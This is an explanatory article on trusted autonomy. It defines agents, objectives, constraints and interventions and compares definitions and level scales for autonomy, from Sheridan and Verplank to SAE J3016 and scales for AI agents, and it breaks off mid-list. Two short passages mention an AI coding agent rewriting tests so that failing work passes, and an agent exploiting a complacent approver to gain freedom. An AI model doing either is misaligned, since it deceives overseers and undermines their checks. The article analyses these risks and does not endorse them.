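# Trusted autonomy: defining and measuring how independently an agent acts, and how constraints and objectives shape its behaviour

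## Agents, objectives, constraints and trust

In engineering, autonomy is the extent to which a robot or software agent pursues its goals without outside intervention. Trusted autonomy is the field of engineering and research concerned with when people can rely on that independence. It covers driverless cars, military drones, spacecraft that spend years out of reach of their controllers, and AI systems that write software. Buyers, regulators and safety officers regularly have to state in writing how autonomous a machine is, but they do not always mean the same thing by the word. As a result, people in regulatory debates misunderstand each other, according to the University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a short guide from 2020. Philosophers and lawyers use the word to mean self-government, a standard that even a hospital patient may not meet. Engineers require only that a system perform some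 task without a human operator guiding it at the time.

### A delivery robot

An imaginary delivery robot can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It is a waist-high cart that carries parcels between buildings on a company site, along paths it shares with pedestrians. The cart is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is everything outside it that it can sense or affect, including paths, weather, doors and pedestrians. Several times a second, the cart observes this environment through cameras and a laser range-finder, then chooses a speed and direction. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. A policy can be a page of instructions that an engineer wrote by hand, or a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

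An agent's objective is what its choices should achieve, maximise or minimise. The cart's owners set its objective, which is a short delivery time. A machine can count as autonomous in the engineering sense without choosing its own goals. The owners also impose constraints, which are limits on the cart's behaviour that apply whatever the objective. The cart must stay at least a metre away from any person, travel below 6 km/h and keep off the road.

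An objective ranks the options, and a constraint removes some of them. Suppose the cart can save forty seconds by brushing past someone at half a metre. If a constraint forbids passing that close, the time saved is irrelevant. If the owners instead write the distance into the objective, as a penalty of thirty seconds for each close pass, the cart still comes out ten seconds ahead, so squeezing past is the right choice under that objective. Much later trouble comes from people writing a penalty when they think they have written a constraint.

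A remote operator can halt the cart or steer it with a joystick, anyone nearby can press the red button on its lid, and the site manager can take it off the paths altogether. Each of these acts is an intervention, meaning that a human or another system corrects, stops or replaces the agent's own choice. A pedestrian who walks in front of the cart has not intervened, because she is part of the environment and the cart brakes according to its own policy. A log that counts every stop as an intervention will therefore make a careful robot appear more dependent on others than it is.

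### A coding agent

The second example, also imaginary, has no body. It is a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs software on its own, usually with a language model choosing each step. It works in a company's repository, the shared store of source code for the company's products and the history of every change to that code. Its environment consists of the files, the command line it uses to run programs, and the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the product still behaves as it should.

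A developer gives the agent a bug report. The agent's objective is to fix the bug and have every test pass. It must work on a separate copy of the code, leave the tests unchanged and stay out of customer data. These constraints are enforced in different ways. The company's servers block all access to customer data, but only an instruction keeps the agent from rewriting a failing test until it passes, which would serve the objective as the developer worded it.

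The developer can cancel the job at any point, and a reviewer can reject the change before it is merged into the main code. An automatic scanner can also block the change, for instance because the new code contains a password. The scanner's block is an intervention even though no human took part. A failing test is not an intervention, because it gives the agent information from the environment and the agent decides for itself how to respond.

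### Why automation is something else

Both agents have to cope with uncertainty about their surroundings, the effects of their actions, and which events are possible. Without this uncertainty, the cart would hardly need a policy. On an empty site with dry ground and open doors, an engineer could measure the route once and store it as a list of movements, such as 80 metres forward, left, 30 metres forward, stop. The cart would then deliver every parcel by automation alone, without observing anything. People, puddles and parked vans make the stored route unreliable, because the right movement then depends on facts the engineer did not have when she wrote the list.

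Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid, analysts at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group (DST Group), based a research agenda on this difference in the group's *So, where are all the robots?* (2016). Their main example is a driverless-car contest that Hyundai held in South Korea in October 2014. Four finalists out of twelve teams had to complete a test circuit, avoid obstacles, stop for pedestrians and obey traffic laws. Everything worked on the first day, but it rained on the second, and observers reported seven different kinds of catastrophic failure in a single eight-minute run, including cars mounting kerbs and running stop lights. Scholz and Reid attributed the failures to perception problems, apparently caused by reflections from the water on the road. Each time, a person had to intervene by climbing in, backing the car onto the road and pointing it the right way again.

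The contest alone doesn't prove much. Cars that worked on dry roads failed on wet ones, and engineers can add wet roads to the conditions they prepare for. Scholz and Reid's main argument is that engineers would never finish making such additions. They want machines that can deal with "fundamental uncertainty", where nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, let alone attach odds to them. On the company site, a month of records would show how many pedestrians stop to let the cart pass, but no records would have helped anyone predict the film crew that lays cables across the path one morning. Scholz and Reid think that making automation more elaborate produces systems that are harder to verify and fail more spectacularly. They also held that, as of 2016, defence forces did not own a single usable system that deserved to be called autonomous.

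Wheeler (2015), another DST Group scientist, gave much less weight to the distinction between automated and autonomous systems. In *Trusted Autonomy*, a technical report on how to forecast the technology, he took the position that both are "still merely machines" that relieve an operator of some decisions and actions. He pointed out that the law hardly distinguishes between them, and that responsibility never passes to the system itself. That seems right for deciding who is responsible for a pedestrian's broken ankle, but it doesn't help someone predict what the cart will do on the first wet day. That person needs to know how much uncertainty the machine can handle.

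### What an agent can do, what it may do, and whether to rely on it

An agent's capability is what it can do unaided, and its permission is what its owners allow it to do unaided. The coding agent can write a repair, add it to the main code and release the result to customers, but the company allows it only to write the repair and propose it for a person to approve or reject. The agent will therefore seem highly autonomous if it is rated by capability, but not if it is rated by permission. Permission can also exceed capability, which is more dangerous. For example, a site manager may allow the cart to run in fog that its cameras cannot see through.

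An agent can stay within its permissions and still behave badly. In *Trusted Autonomy*, a magazine column about software agents on the internet, Huhns and Buell (2002) distinguished security from trust. For them, security is about checking who a party is and authorising its actions, while trust is about whether that party chooses the right actions from those authorised. The coding agent, for example, may be authorised to delete an old file in its own copy of the code, but that doesn't settle whether it should.

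Trust is the willingness to rely on an agent when its failure would cause loss or harm, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify that reliance. Wheeler makes a similar distinction, defining trustworthiness as how well a system performs its task without operator intervention and relating trust to the operator's perception of the system. Theories of trust go well beyond these definitions, and some hold that people can have confidence in a machine but cannot trust it.

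People's trust in an automated aid can differ from how well it performs. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, describe experiments in which Dzindolet and colleagues gave people an automated aid for a task they could also do by hand. Participants with no experience of the aid tended to assume that it was good and relied on it even when their own judgement was better, an error that researchers call misuse. After working with the aid, they neglected it in cases where it outperformed them, which is called disuse. Disuse disappeared once the experimenters gave participants a running comparison between the aid's performance and their own. A survey that finds high trust in a robot therefore shows what the respondents believe, and separate evidence about the robot is needed to show that they are right.

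### Where "trusted autonomy" comes from

Abbass and colleagues credit Huhns and Buell, both at the University of South Carolina, with coining the phrase "trusted autonomy" in a 2002 column. The column's reasoning still motivates the field. As missions grow longer and more complicated, nobody can anticipate every situation the controlling software will meet, so nobody can test it fully. People will end up trusting the software anyway, and Huhns and Buell wanted that trust to have a principled basis.

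Technology forecasters at DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, set up work under the name "trusted autonomy" in 2007, which led to Wheeler's report. He defined trusted autonomy as a field of research that aims to minimise operator intervention and oversight in the planning and execution of tasks. Read literally, a machine left unsupervised would meet that aim even if it were not trustworthy, so the definition needs to be read with his account of trustworthiness. Scholz and Reid's agenda became a research initiative called Program Tyche. In a set of slides, DST Group (2016) gave it the goal of bringing Australia into the world's top five in the science of trusted autonomous systems within seven years. A research centre followed. Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* reported that the centre had $50 million over seven years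 and that its first members were BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, DefendTex and the Department of Defence.

Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy in Big Data*, conjectured that the main obstacle to autonomous machines was lack of trust, while Scholz and Reid blamed the machines' inability to deal with uncertainty. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If people distrust a car because it drives over kerbs in the rain, their distrust is justified, and a campaign to raise trust would do harm until someone repairs the car.

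The programme's best-known product is *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018), a book of twenty-one chapters on autonomy, trust and the combination of the two. The defence department paid to make it free to read. The editors begin with an agent that acts in an environment and add that it must persist, since an agent destroyed by its first action would show little autonomy. They describe action as the use of capability to achieve intent, given awareness.

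That picture is older than the book. Lambert and Scholz, in *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare*, a 2005 paper on military networks, trace it to work that Lambert published in 1999, and they spell out how it operates. Intent is a set of effects that the agent wants at particular future times. Awareness is its grasp of the current situation. A capability, in their broad usage, is anything that can change the agent's awareness of the world, typically by changing the world. The agent works out where each sequence of capabilities would leave it, and chooses the sequence whose predicted states deviate least from the intended ones:

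$$\text{minimise} \sum_k \text{difference}(\text{Intent}_{t,k},\ \text{Awareness}_k)$$

Here *t* is the moment of decision and *k* runs over the future times that matter. Suppose the cart intends to have 200 metres left after three minutes and none after six. It predicts that the courtyard route would leave 250 metres and then none, which gives deviations of 50 and 0, a total of 50. The perimeter path would leave 210 metres and then 70, which gives deviations of 10 and 70, a total of 80. The cart takes the courtyard route because its total is smaller. If a crowd comes out of the canteen a minute later, the cart's awareness changes and it has to recalculate.

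Lambert and Scholz stress that the three elements affect one another. If capability stays fixed and awareness falls, the agent can achieve less of its intent. A cart with a fogged camera has the same motors as before, but it can no longer tell whether it is a metre away from anyone, so the courtyard is closed to it and it cannot make the delivery in six minutes. The formula contains no constraint, so the metre of clearance has to be applied beforehand, by removing every route that would violate it.

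Anyone rating an agent's autonomy must first specify the task and whom the agent is supposed to be independent of, because autonomy in one function does not imply autonomy in another. In the University of Queensland's example, an aircraft that holds its own course still needs people to refuel it. The rater then considers the agent's surroundings and how uncertain they are, what the agent can do there unaided, what it is permitted to do, how often people intervene, and how detailed their instructions are. The rater also considers what the agent's objective and constraints will lead it to do in situations where nobody has observed it, and whether it will keep to the constraints when breaking them would be advantageous. The decision about how much independence to grant comes last, and also depends on how serious a failure would be.

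## Choosing a definition of autonomy

Whether a thermostat is more autonomous than a coding agent depends on the definition of autonomy. The thermostat can run for years without anyone's help, while the coding agent may stop for approval several times an hour. Some definitions are based on how rarely people intervene, others on how much the machine decides for itself, and others on who holds authority over it.

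### How researchers use the word

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) examines what robot researchers mean by autonomy. It covers all 500 full papers that two conferences and two journals in the field published up to July 2023 with a word beginning with "auton" in the title, abstract or keywords. Four annotators worked through 40 of the papers until they agreed on a procedure and a set of categories. A single annotator then read each of the other 460, asking for a second opinion on unclear cases.

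In 238 papers the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 contained a definition, though 137 of those merely implied one. Of the 235, 178 (75.7%) meant operational autonomy, the degree to which human operators stay out of the robot's work while it runs. Other meanings were much rarer, and a paper could contain more than one:

- 49 papers meant shared autonomy, where human and robot both steer towards a goal.
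- 34 meant cognitive autonomy, such as making decisions or reasoning about right and wrong.
- 18 meant that nobody had specified the robot's behaviour beforehand.
- 4 meant physical freedom, such as being able to move about or recharge.
- 3 meant intentional autonomy, the robot's own pursuit of a goal that it represents internally.

A robot that wanders at random with nobody at the controls has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. Confusing different meanings of autonomy can make findings look contradictory. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered it. Both results may be right, because autonomy apparently meant less human intervention in the first study and greater mental ability in the second.

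The counts cover one research field and mostly rely on one reader's judgement of each paper, but a few misreadings would not overturn a three-quarters majority. They show what researchers usually mean by autonomy, which may not be what a buyer or regulator needs to know.

### Working without help

In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), the control engineer Panos Antsaklis defines autonomy relative to a stated set of goals and a stated set of uncertainties, because "autonomous", like "optimal", means little until someone adds "with respect to what". A system is autonomous for those goals and uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals despite all the uncertainties, without outside help. It has more autonomy if it achieves more goals, copes with more uncertainty or needs less intervention, and Antsaklis also expresses this as a formula. Ordinary cruise control has a little autonomy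 because it holds a car's speed only on moderate slopes. A version that detects a steep hill ahead and changes gear in time has more.

Two machines are easy to compare when one can handle everything the other can, and more. It gets harder when one delivery cart can handle rain but not crowds and another the reverse, because someone has to decide how much each condition matters.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement that the agent succeed. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and builds a five-level scale on that definition. The user is whoever made the initial request, human or AI, and involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision. An agent that works alone all night and ruins the code it was meant to repair is highly autonomous by this definition,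 but by Antsaklis's it is not autonomous at all with respect to repairing the code.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly equates low autonomy with frequent pauses for approval.

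The EU's AI Act sets only a minimum level of autonomy for the systems it covers. According to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" means some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the guidelines as requiring a "reasonable degree" of independence, which excludes systems that people operate entirely by hand. This test helps decide whether the Act covers a product, but it doesn't show which of two products that pass is more autonomous.

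### Making choices

*A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) defines autonomy as the ability to select an intermediate goal, or a course of action for reaching it, and to approve or reject past and future choices on the way to an overall goal. People can still set the overall goal. The delivery cart qualifies if it decides to cut through the courtyard and then abandons that plan when a crowd appears. Gyagenda and Roth tie autonomy to a purpose and a required standard of performance, so a machine becomes more autonomous by having more of the capabilities its task requires and by using them better. They propose metrics for both.

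Antsaklis's definition lets a machine reach its goals by any method. Gyagenda and Roth object that a machine's inner workings matter, because an observer who looks only at behaviour cannot tell an autonomous machine from an automatic one. Antsaklis's definition is the better choice if all that matters is whether parcels arrive under known conditions. But it is only as good as the rater's list of uncertainties. If the cart meets a condition nobody listed, it matters a great deal whether it can choose another route or only replay a stored one.

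*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) allows an autonomous agent to receive outside input, provided that the agent remains the main place where decisions are made. It denies autonomy to trading programs that rigidly execute a firm's pre-programmed strategy, even if they trade at great scale. These programs would rate as highly autonomous if judged by user involvement alone. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), supports the stricter view: an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning.

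Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, thought it was a mistake to call a whole agent autonomous, because even people do not control all their actions or everything that goes on inside them. He instead defined autonomy for one attribute at a time, such as mobility. Under his definition, which does not allow for degrees, an agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several policies for using that attribute and can change policy while running.

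Sanchis tested the idea with a program that moved around a network of Linux computers and collected the names of logged-in users. It had two policies for moving, which were to travel in a circuit or to jump to a random machine. One component picked a policy by fixed rules, and a random draw then determined whether the program followed that choice, made a random jump or ended. Because of the draw, nobody could steer the program by controlling its inputs. The program was autonomous in mobility but not in perception, because it had only one policy for perception.

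Naming the attribute is good practice, but the random draw is hard to defend as a mark of autonomy. A cart that always takes the best route would fail Sanchis's test unless an engineer made it sometimes take a worse one.

The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is stricter still. It defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that functions without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". The German research institute bidt points out in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems* that this definition of autonomy contradicts several others, in which people set the goal beforehand. It also differs from the AI Act, where "autonomy" covers roughly what the standard calls automation. A contract that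 cites both the standard and the Act therefore needs to state which sense it uses.

### Who holds authority

Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) starts from the relation between a client and a contractor. The client specifies every step in closed delegation but only a result in open delegation, often because the contractor will know things about local conditions that the client cannot. Autonomy can then mean self-sufficiency, where the contractor does not depend on the client for resources, or it can refer to how much the contractor decides. A contractor with executive autonomy only carries out a given plan, one with planning autonomy chooses the plan, and one with goal autonomy can find its own goals.

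The contractor's autonomy grows as the client specifies less, leaves more decisions open, and stops checking the result or leaves the checking to the contractor. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that this makes the client more likely to get something other than what was asked for. For example, a coding agent told to fix one bug might also change the function next to it.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, makes authority the only test. A mandate is a record, which the principal can revoke, of what an agent may do on that principal's behalf. With $J_t$ standing for the mandate at time *t*, Ferreira's rule for classifying agents is

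$$J_t = \emptyset \Rightarrow \text{autonomous}, \qquad J_t \neq \emptyset \Rightarrow \text{delegated}$$

Under this rule, an agent is either autonomous or delegated, with no degrees in between. The classification doesn't depend on where the agent's goals came from or who owns it. An owner may be able to switch an agent off but have no authority over what it does while it is on. A driverless car is delegated, however well it drives, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that plays a game against itself.

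The rule applies only to agents, and Ferreira requires five things of an agent: standing goals, perception, some appraisal of what matters in the situation, choice within constraints, and revision in response to feedback. A thermostat doesn't meet these requirements, but its temperature setting still counts as a minimal mandate, so the thermostat is a "delegated system".

Ferreira's scheme is useful for tracing responsibility. While a mandate is in force, the principal answers for the agent's behaviour, and without one the current owner does. If agent *i* passes work to agent *j*, everything that *j* may do must lie within what *i* granted:

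$$\mathcal{B}_{j} \subseteq \mathcal{B}_{i \to j}$$

If the coding agent has no access to customer data, it cannot give a helper program that access. The drawback is that nearly every machine on sale counts as delegated, including both a cart that someone drives by joystick and one that runs unattended for a month.

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, consider it an error to equate autonomy with independence. Their argument, which comes from Kant's ethics, has four steps:

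1. Behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it, as well as its physical causes. A mosquito's bite fails this test, and so does a hiccup. Holding one's breath to stop the hiccups passes.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Reasons that justify an action for one agent must justify it for everyone to whom they apply. An agent must therefore be able to suppose, without defeating its own purpose, that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Lying for convenience fails, because nobody would believe the lies if everyone told them.
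4. Ethical principles are simply such conditions of coherence, so an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is open to doubt. An egoist can treat his own advantage as a reason for him alone without obviously contradicting himself. The conclusion also complicates blame, since it implies that a calculated fraud was never an autonomous action of the fraudster. Hooker and Kim offer a standard for calling a machine truly autonomous, and a machine that met it would be safer for being autonomous. They do not claim that anyone can or should build one.

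### The definitions applied to three machines

The table assumes that the cart normally runs without an operator, the coding agent needs approval before its repairs enter the main code, and the thermostat keeps one room at a temperature someone has set. Ferreira classifies coding agents and thermostats directly. The other verdicts come from applying each definition's wording.

| Definition | Delivery cart | Coding agent | Thermostat |
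|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves goals under uncertainty (Antsaklis) | Autonomous for deliveries, in the conditions it can handle | Autonomous for writing repairs, for the kinds of bug it can fix | Autonomous for one goal under little uncertainty, so a low degree |
| Operates without user involvement (Feng and colleagues) | High, unless someone steers or supervises it | Moderate, and low if it must ask before each step | High, if a definition written for AI agents is stretched to cover it |
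| Selects intermediate goals and actions (Gyagenda and Roth) | Yes, it picks and revises its route | Yes, it picks and revises its method of repair | No, its response is fixed |
| Chooses nondeterministically, for one attribute (Sanchis) | For routes, only if it can switch unpredictably between routing policies | Possibly for its method of repair, if the language model's output is partly random | No, it has one policy |
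| Can change its own goal or domain of use (ISO/IEC) | No, it is automated | No, it is automated | No, it is automated |
| Receives an open task (Falcone and Castelfranchi) | Planning autonomy | Planning autonomy, with the company checking the result | Executive autonomy at most |
| Has no principal with retained authority (Ferreira) | No, it is delegated | No, it is delegated | No, it is a delegated system and not an agent |
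| Acts on coherent, and so ethical, reasons (Hooker and Kim) | No, its owners impose its limits from outside | Doubtful, since the reasons it states may not be the true ones | No, its behaviour has only a physical explanation |

The definitions differ most clearly on the thermostat. It operates without people, so it scores well under definitions that test only for their absence. Sanchis noted that two widely used definitions from the 1990s already counted thermostats as autonomous agents. The thermostat ranks lowest once a definition also requires an agent to handle difficult conditions or have real alternatives. The cart and the coding agent are mostly rated the same, except under definitions that take the approval step into account.

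### The capable agent that has to ask

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Two copies of the coding agent could have the same language model and tools, and each could be able to repair 90 of 100 test bugs unaided. If the first released its repairs without asking and the second had to get a developer's approval before every edit, they would rate the second as far less autonomous.

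Under Antsaklis's definition, whether the two copies are equally autonomous depends on how the rater words the goal. They are equal if the goal is to work out a correct repair, because the second copy can find one without the developer's help. If the goal is to get the repair into the product, the second copy is less autonomous because it cannot do that without intervention. Under Gyagenda and Roth's definition, both copies get credit for choosing a method, although the second shares the job of approving choices with a person. Ferreira would call both copies delegated.

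*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still have to seek approval first. The team, at ExxonMobil, rates capability and permission separately, and describes a data-engineering agent that the company deliberately gave less permission than its capability would support. Permission also varies from place to place while capability stays the same. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, gives the example of a robot that can run a warehouse by itself but is not therefore entitled to work with the same freedom in a care home.

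Evaluators often overlook the distinction. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Such a benchmark would give both copies a score of 90, without showing that a developer checked every edit one of them made. If the company removed the approval step, the second copy would become much more autonomous in Feng and colleagues' sense, but its benchmark score would still be 90.

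### Matching the definition to the purpose

Antsaklis's definition works best for comparing designs. Under it, the rater must write down the goals and the conditions, and a machine that works alone but fails gets no credit. Two carts can then be compared on the same deliveries in the same weather. If the machine will meet conditions that nobody can list, the buyer should also find out which choices it can make for itself, as Gyagenda and Roth propose. It is also worth naming the function, as Sanchis does, but without the random draw.

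Responsibility depends on authority, so it is useful to ask, as Ferreira does, who authorised the machine to act, for what, and who could have withdrawn that authority. Falcone and Castelfranchi also ask how much the client left for the machine to decide and who was supposed to check the result. If the cart injures someone in fog, the answers point to the site manager who let it run in those conditions. They do not settle legal liability, because Ferreira's scheme is a theory and a court may divide the blame differently.

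Feng and colleagues' definition is useful for setting oversight because it describes when a person will be involved. It needs to be paired with a rating of capability, since low user involvement is reasonable only when the agent is competent. The oversight plan should also record the result of the ISO/IEC test separately, because a machine that can change its own goal or domain of use can end up operating outside the conditions under which people approved it.

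A usable statement about the cart might read: "It delivers parcels between four buildings, in daylight and in dry weather or light rain, choosing its own route. An operator is on call but does not watch it. The site manager authorises its use and can withdraw it at any time." This does not include the word "autonomous", but it gives readers most of what they would need to decide whether the cart counts as autonomous under whichever of the main definitions they prefer.

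## Placing a system on a scale of autonomy levels

Buyers and regulators usually want a number rather than a paragraph on where a system may operate, who is on call and who can withdraw its permission. A scale of autonomy levels gives them one. The scale ranks several ways to divide work and authority between human and machine, and a rater picks the one that fits the system. The number means little to readers who don't know what the scale ranks, and the best-known scales rank different things.

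### Ten levels for one decision

The scale that most later ones imitate comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a fully autonomous robot for such work, so Sheridan and Verplank laid out the possibilities between manual control and full automation. Later authors shortened their table to a list:

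1. The human does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
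9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

Suppose the delivery cart finds its usual path blocked and could go through the courtyard instead. At level 4 it suggests the courtyard and leaves the steering to the remote operator. At level 5 it waits for the operator to press a button before setting off. At level 6 it announces the detour and sets off after ten seconds unless the operator objects. If the operator is away and doesn't respond, the cart stays put at level 5 but drives into the courtyard at level 6.

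To rate a decision, the rater asks who picks the action, whether the machine needs consent, and what the human learns afterwards. Levels 2 to 4 concern how the machine helps with options, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern reporting. A cart at level 9 therefore drives as freely as one at level 7 but reports less to its operator.

The original table was narrower in scope than most of its later uses. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that it ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the human and the computer do, and that its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Other researchers later used it to rate whole robots. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Goodrich and Schultz's survey *Human-Robot Interaction* (2007) reports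 a similar warning from Miller and Parasuraman that such scales work best for one subtask at a time and that a rating of a whole system is an average over its tasks.

### Rating four functions separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by dividing what a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each function gets its own rating between fully manual and fully automatic, so one system can have four different ratings.

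When a remote operator steers a cart with a joystick, the cart's cameras still collect information and its software still marks pedestrians on the operator's screen. Information gathering and analysis are highly automatic, but the operator makes the decisions. A single rating of "remote controlled" would leave out that the operator will probably not see a child the software has failed to mark.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate. They propose that designers first consider how each kind of automation affects the people who work with it, then how reliable it is and how harmful a wrong decision would be. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that illustrates why it matters which function is automated. Thirty people carried out a simulated control task with different parts of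 it automated, and the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked normally, they performed best when the computer carried out the chosen actions. After a failure, people recovered less well if the computer had been doing this part of the task for them.

That was a simulation, and its results may not carry over to a control room. David Kaber of North Carolina State University later suggested that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. His paper opened a journal issue on such frameworks, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him in a published response, and urged researchers to study the design problems of real plants rather than constrained, artificial tasks. The division into four functions is still a useful checklist, but a rater cannot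 use it to predict how well people will cope.

### Six levels for road vehicles

The scale with the most practical influence applies only to driving. It is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, first issued it in 2014, and the April 2021 edition was still current in March 2026.

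The levels in J3016 differ in who performs the "dynamic driving task" and who performs the "fallback". The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is taking over or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches its limits.

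| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who must be ready to take over | Limited |
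| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important boundary for the person in the driver's seat is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, that person is driving and has to watch the road, even if their hands and feet have little to do. From level 3, the system is driving while it is switched on. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that SAE coloured its chart of the levels blue and green to make this division obvious.

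The boundary between levels 3 and 4 has caused more confusion. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* lists the clarification of this boundary among the main changes in the 2021 edition, along with new terms for remote support. The two levels differ in what happens when the system can no longer drive, for example because heavy rain begins. A level 3 system prompts the user to take over, so the user may look away from the road but may not fall asleep. A level 4 system has to reach a safe stop by itself if nobody responds. J3016 assigns roles in driving but does not determine legal liability for a crash.

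The last column of the table refers to the "operational design domain", the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to work. These can include road types, speeds, weather, times of day and a mapped area. Only level 5 has no such limits, though a level 5 car need not drive in conditions that would stop a competent human driver, such as a blizzard.

Because the level and the domain are separate, a higher level does not imply a more capable vehicle. A shuttle that needs no human fallback on one kilometre of private road is at level 4, while a car that can drive itself on every motorway in a country but needs a user on standby is at level 3. A buyer who knows only the level knows very little about where the vehicle can go.

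J3016 rates the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can be at level 2 in town and level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. Automatic emergency braking doesn't raise the level, because it acts only for a moment and the scale counts systems that perform the driving task on a sustained basis. The standard advises against using the word "autonomous", partly because it can hide a vehicle's dependence on outside communication.

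The delivery cart falls outside J3016, which covers motor vehicles on roads, but its owners could still use the standard's two main questions. The cart's domain is the paths between four buildings, in daylight and in dry weather or light rain. If the cart can pull over and wait by itself in fog, its fallback resembles level 4. If it keeps moving until the remote operator takes over, it resembles level 3, and an operator who is on call but not watching is a poor safeguard.

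### Levels for AI agents

A scale based on who watches the road doesn't apply to a coding agent, so a scale for AI agents needs another basis. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the role left to the user. In their example, a user asks an agent how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent's model, tools and request stay the same throughout, and the developers vary only how it involves the user.

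At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the work and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it. They divide the tasks, and she can take over any part of the agent's work. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for her preferences and expertise. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take control.

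At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts her only when it cannot continue without her, for example because it needs a password or her consent to an action with serious consequences. At level 5 she is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Each step up the scale removes some of the user's means of control, so a rater can place a system fairly easily by listing what the user can still do. Feng and colleagues worry most about the quality of the control that remains. An approver who has lost interest may agree to everything, and an agent whose goals conflict with hers could exploit this to gain more freedom. They think the risks of a level 5 agent may usually outweigh its benefits, except in cases such as a closed test environment or material so complex that a user's interference would make the result worse.

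They also propose an experiment for finding an agent's level, called assisted evaluation. Testers set a pass mark and first run the agent without help. If it reaches the mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. Otherwise they repeat the test with a user who approves and rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and keep adding help until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its level.

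This procedure fits poorly with their own definition, under which autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Suppose the company's coding agent has to ask before every edit, and the testers turn this requirement off to run the first round. A capable agent will pass without help and be rated level 5, although at the company it never changes a line without permission. Testers who want to rate the product have to leave its approval steps on.

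Some researchers doubt that one scale is enough. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in August 2026, rates an agent on four properties. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), describes them as follows:

- Autonomy runs from A.0, where the system depends entirely on its operator, to A.5, where it needs no supervision in any situation. The researchers adapted this scale from the one for driving.
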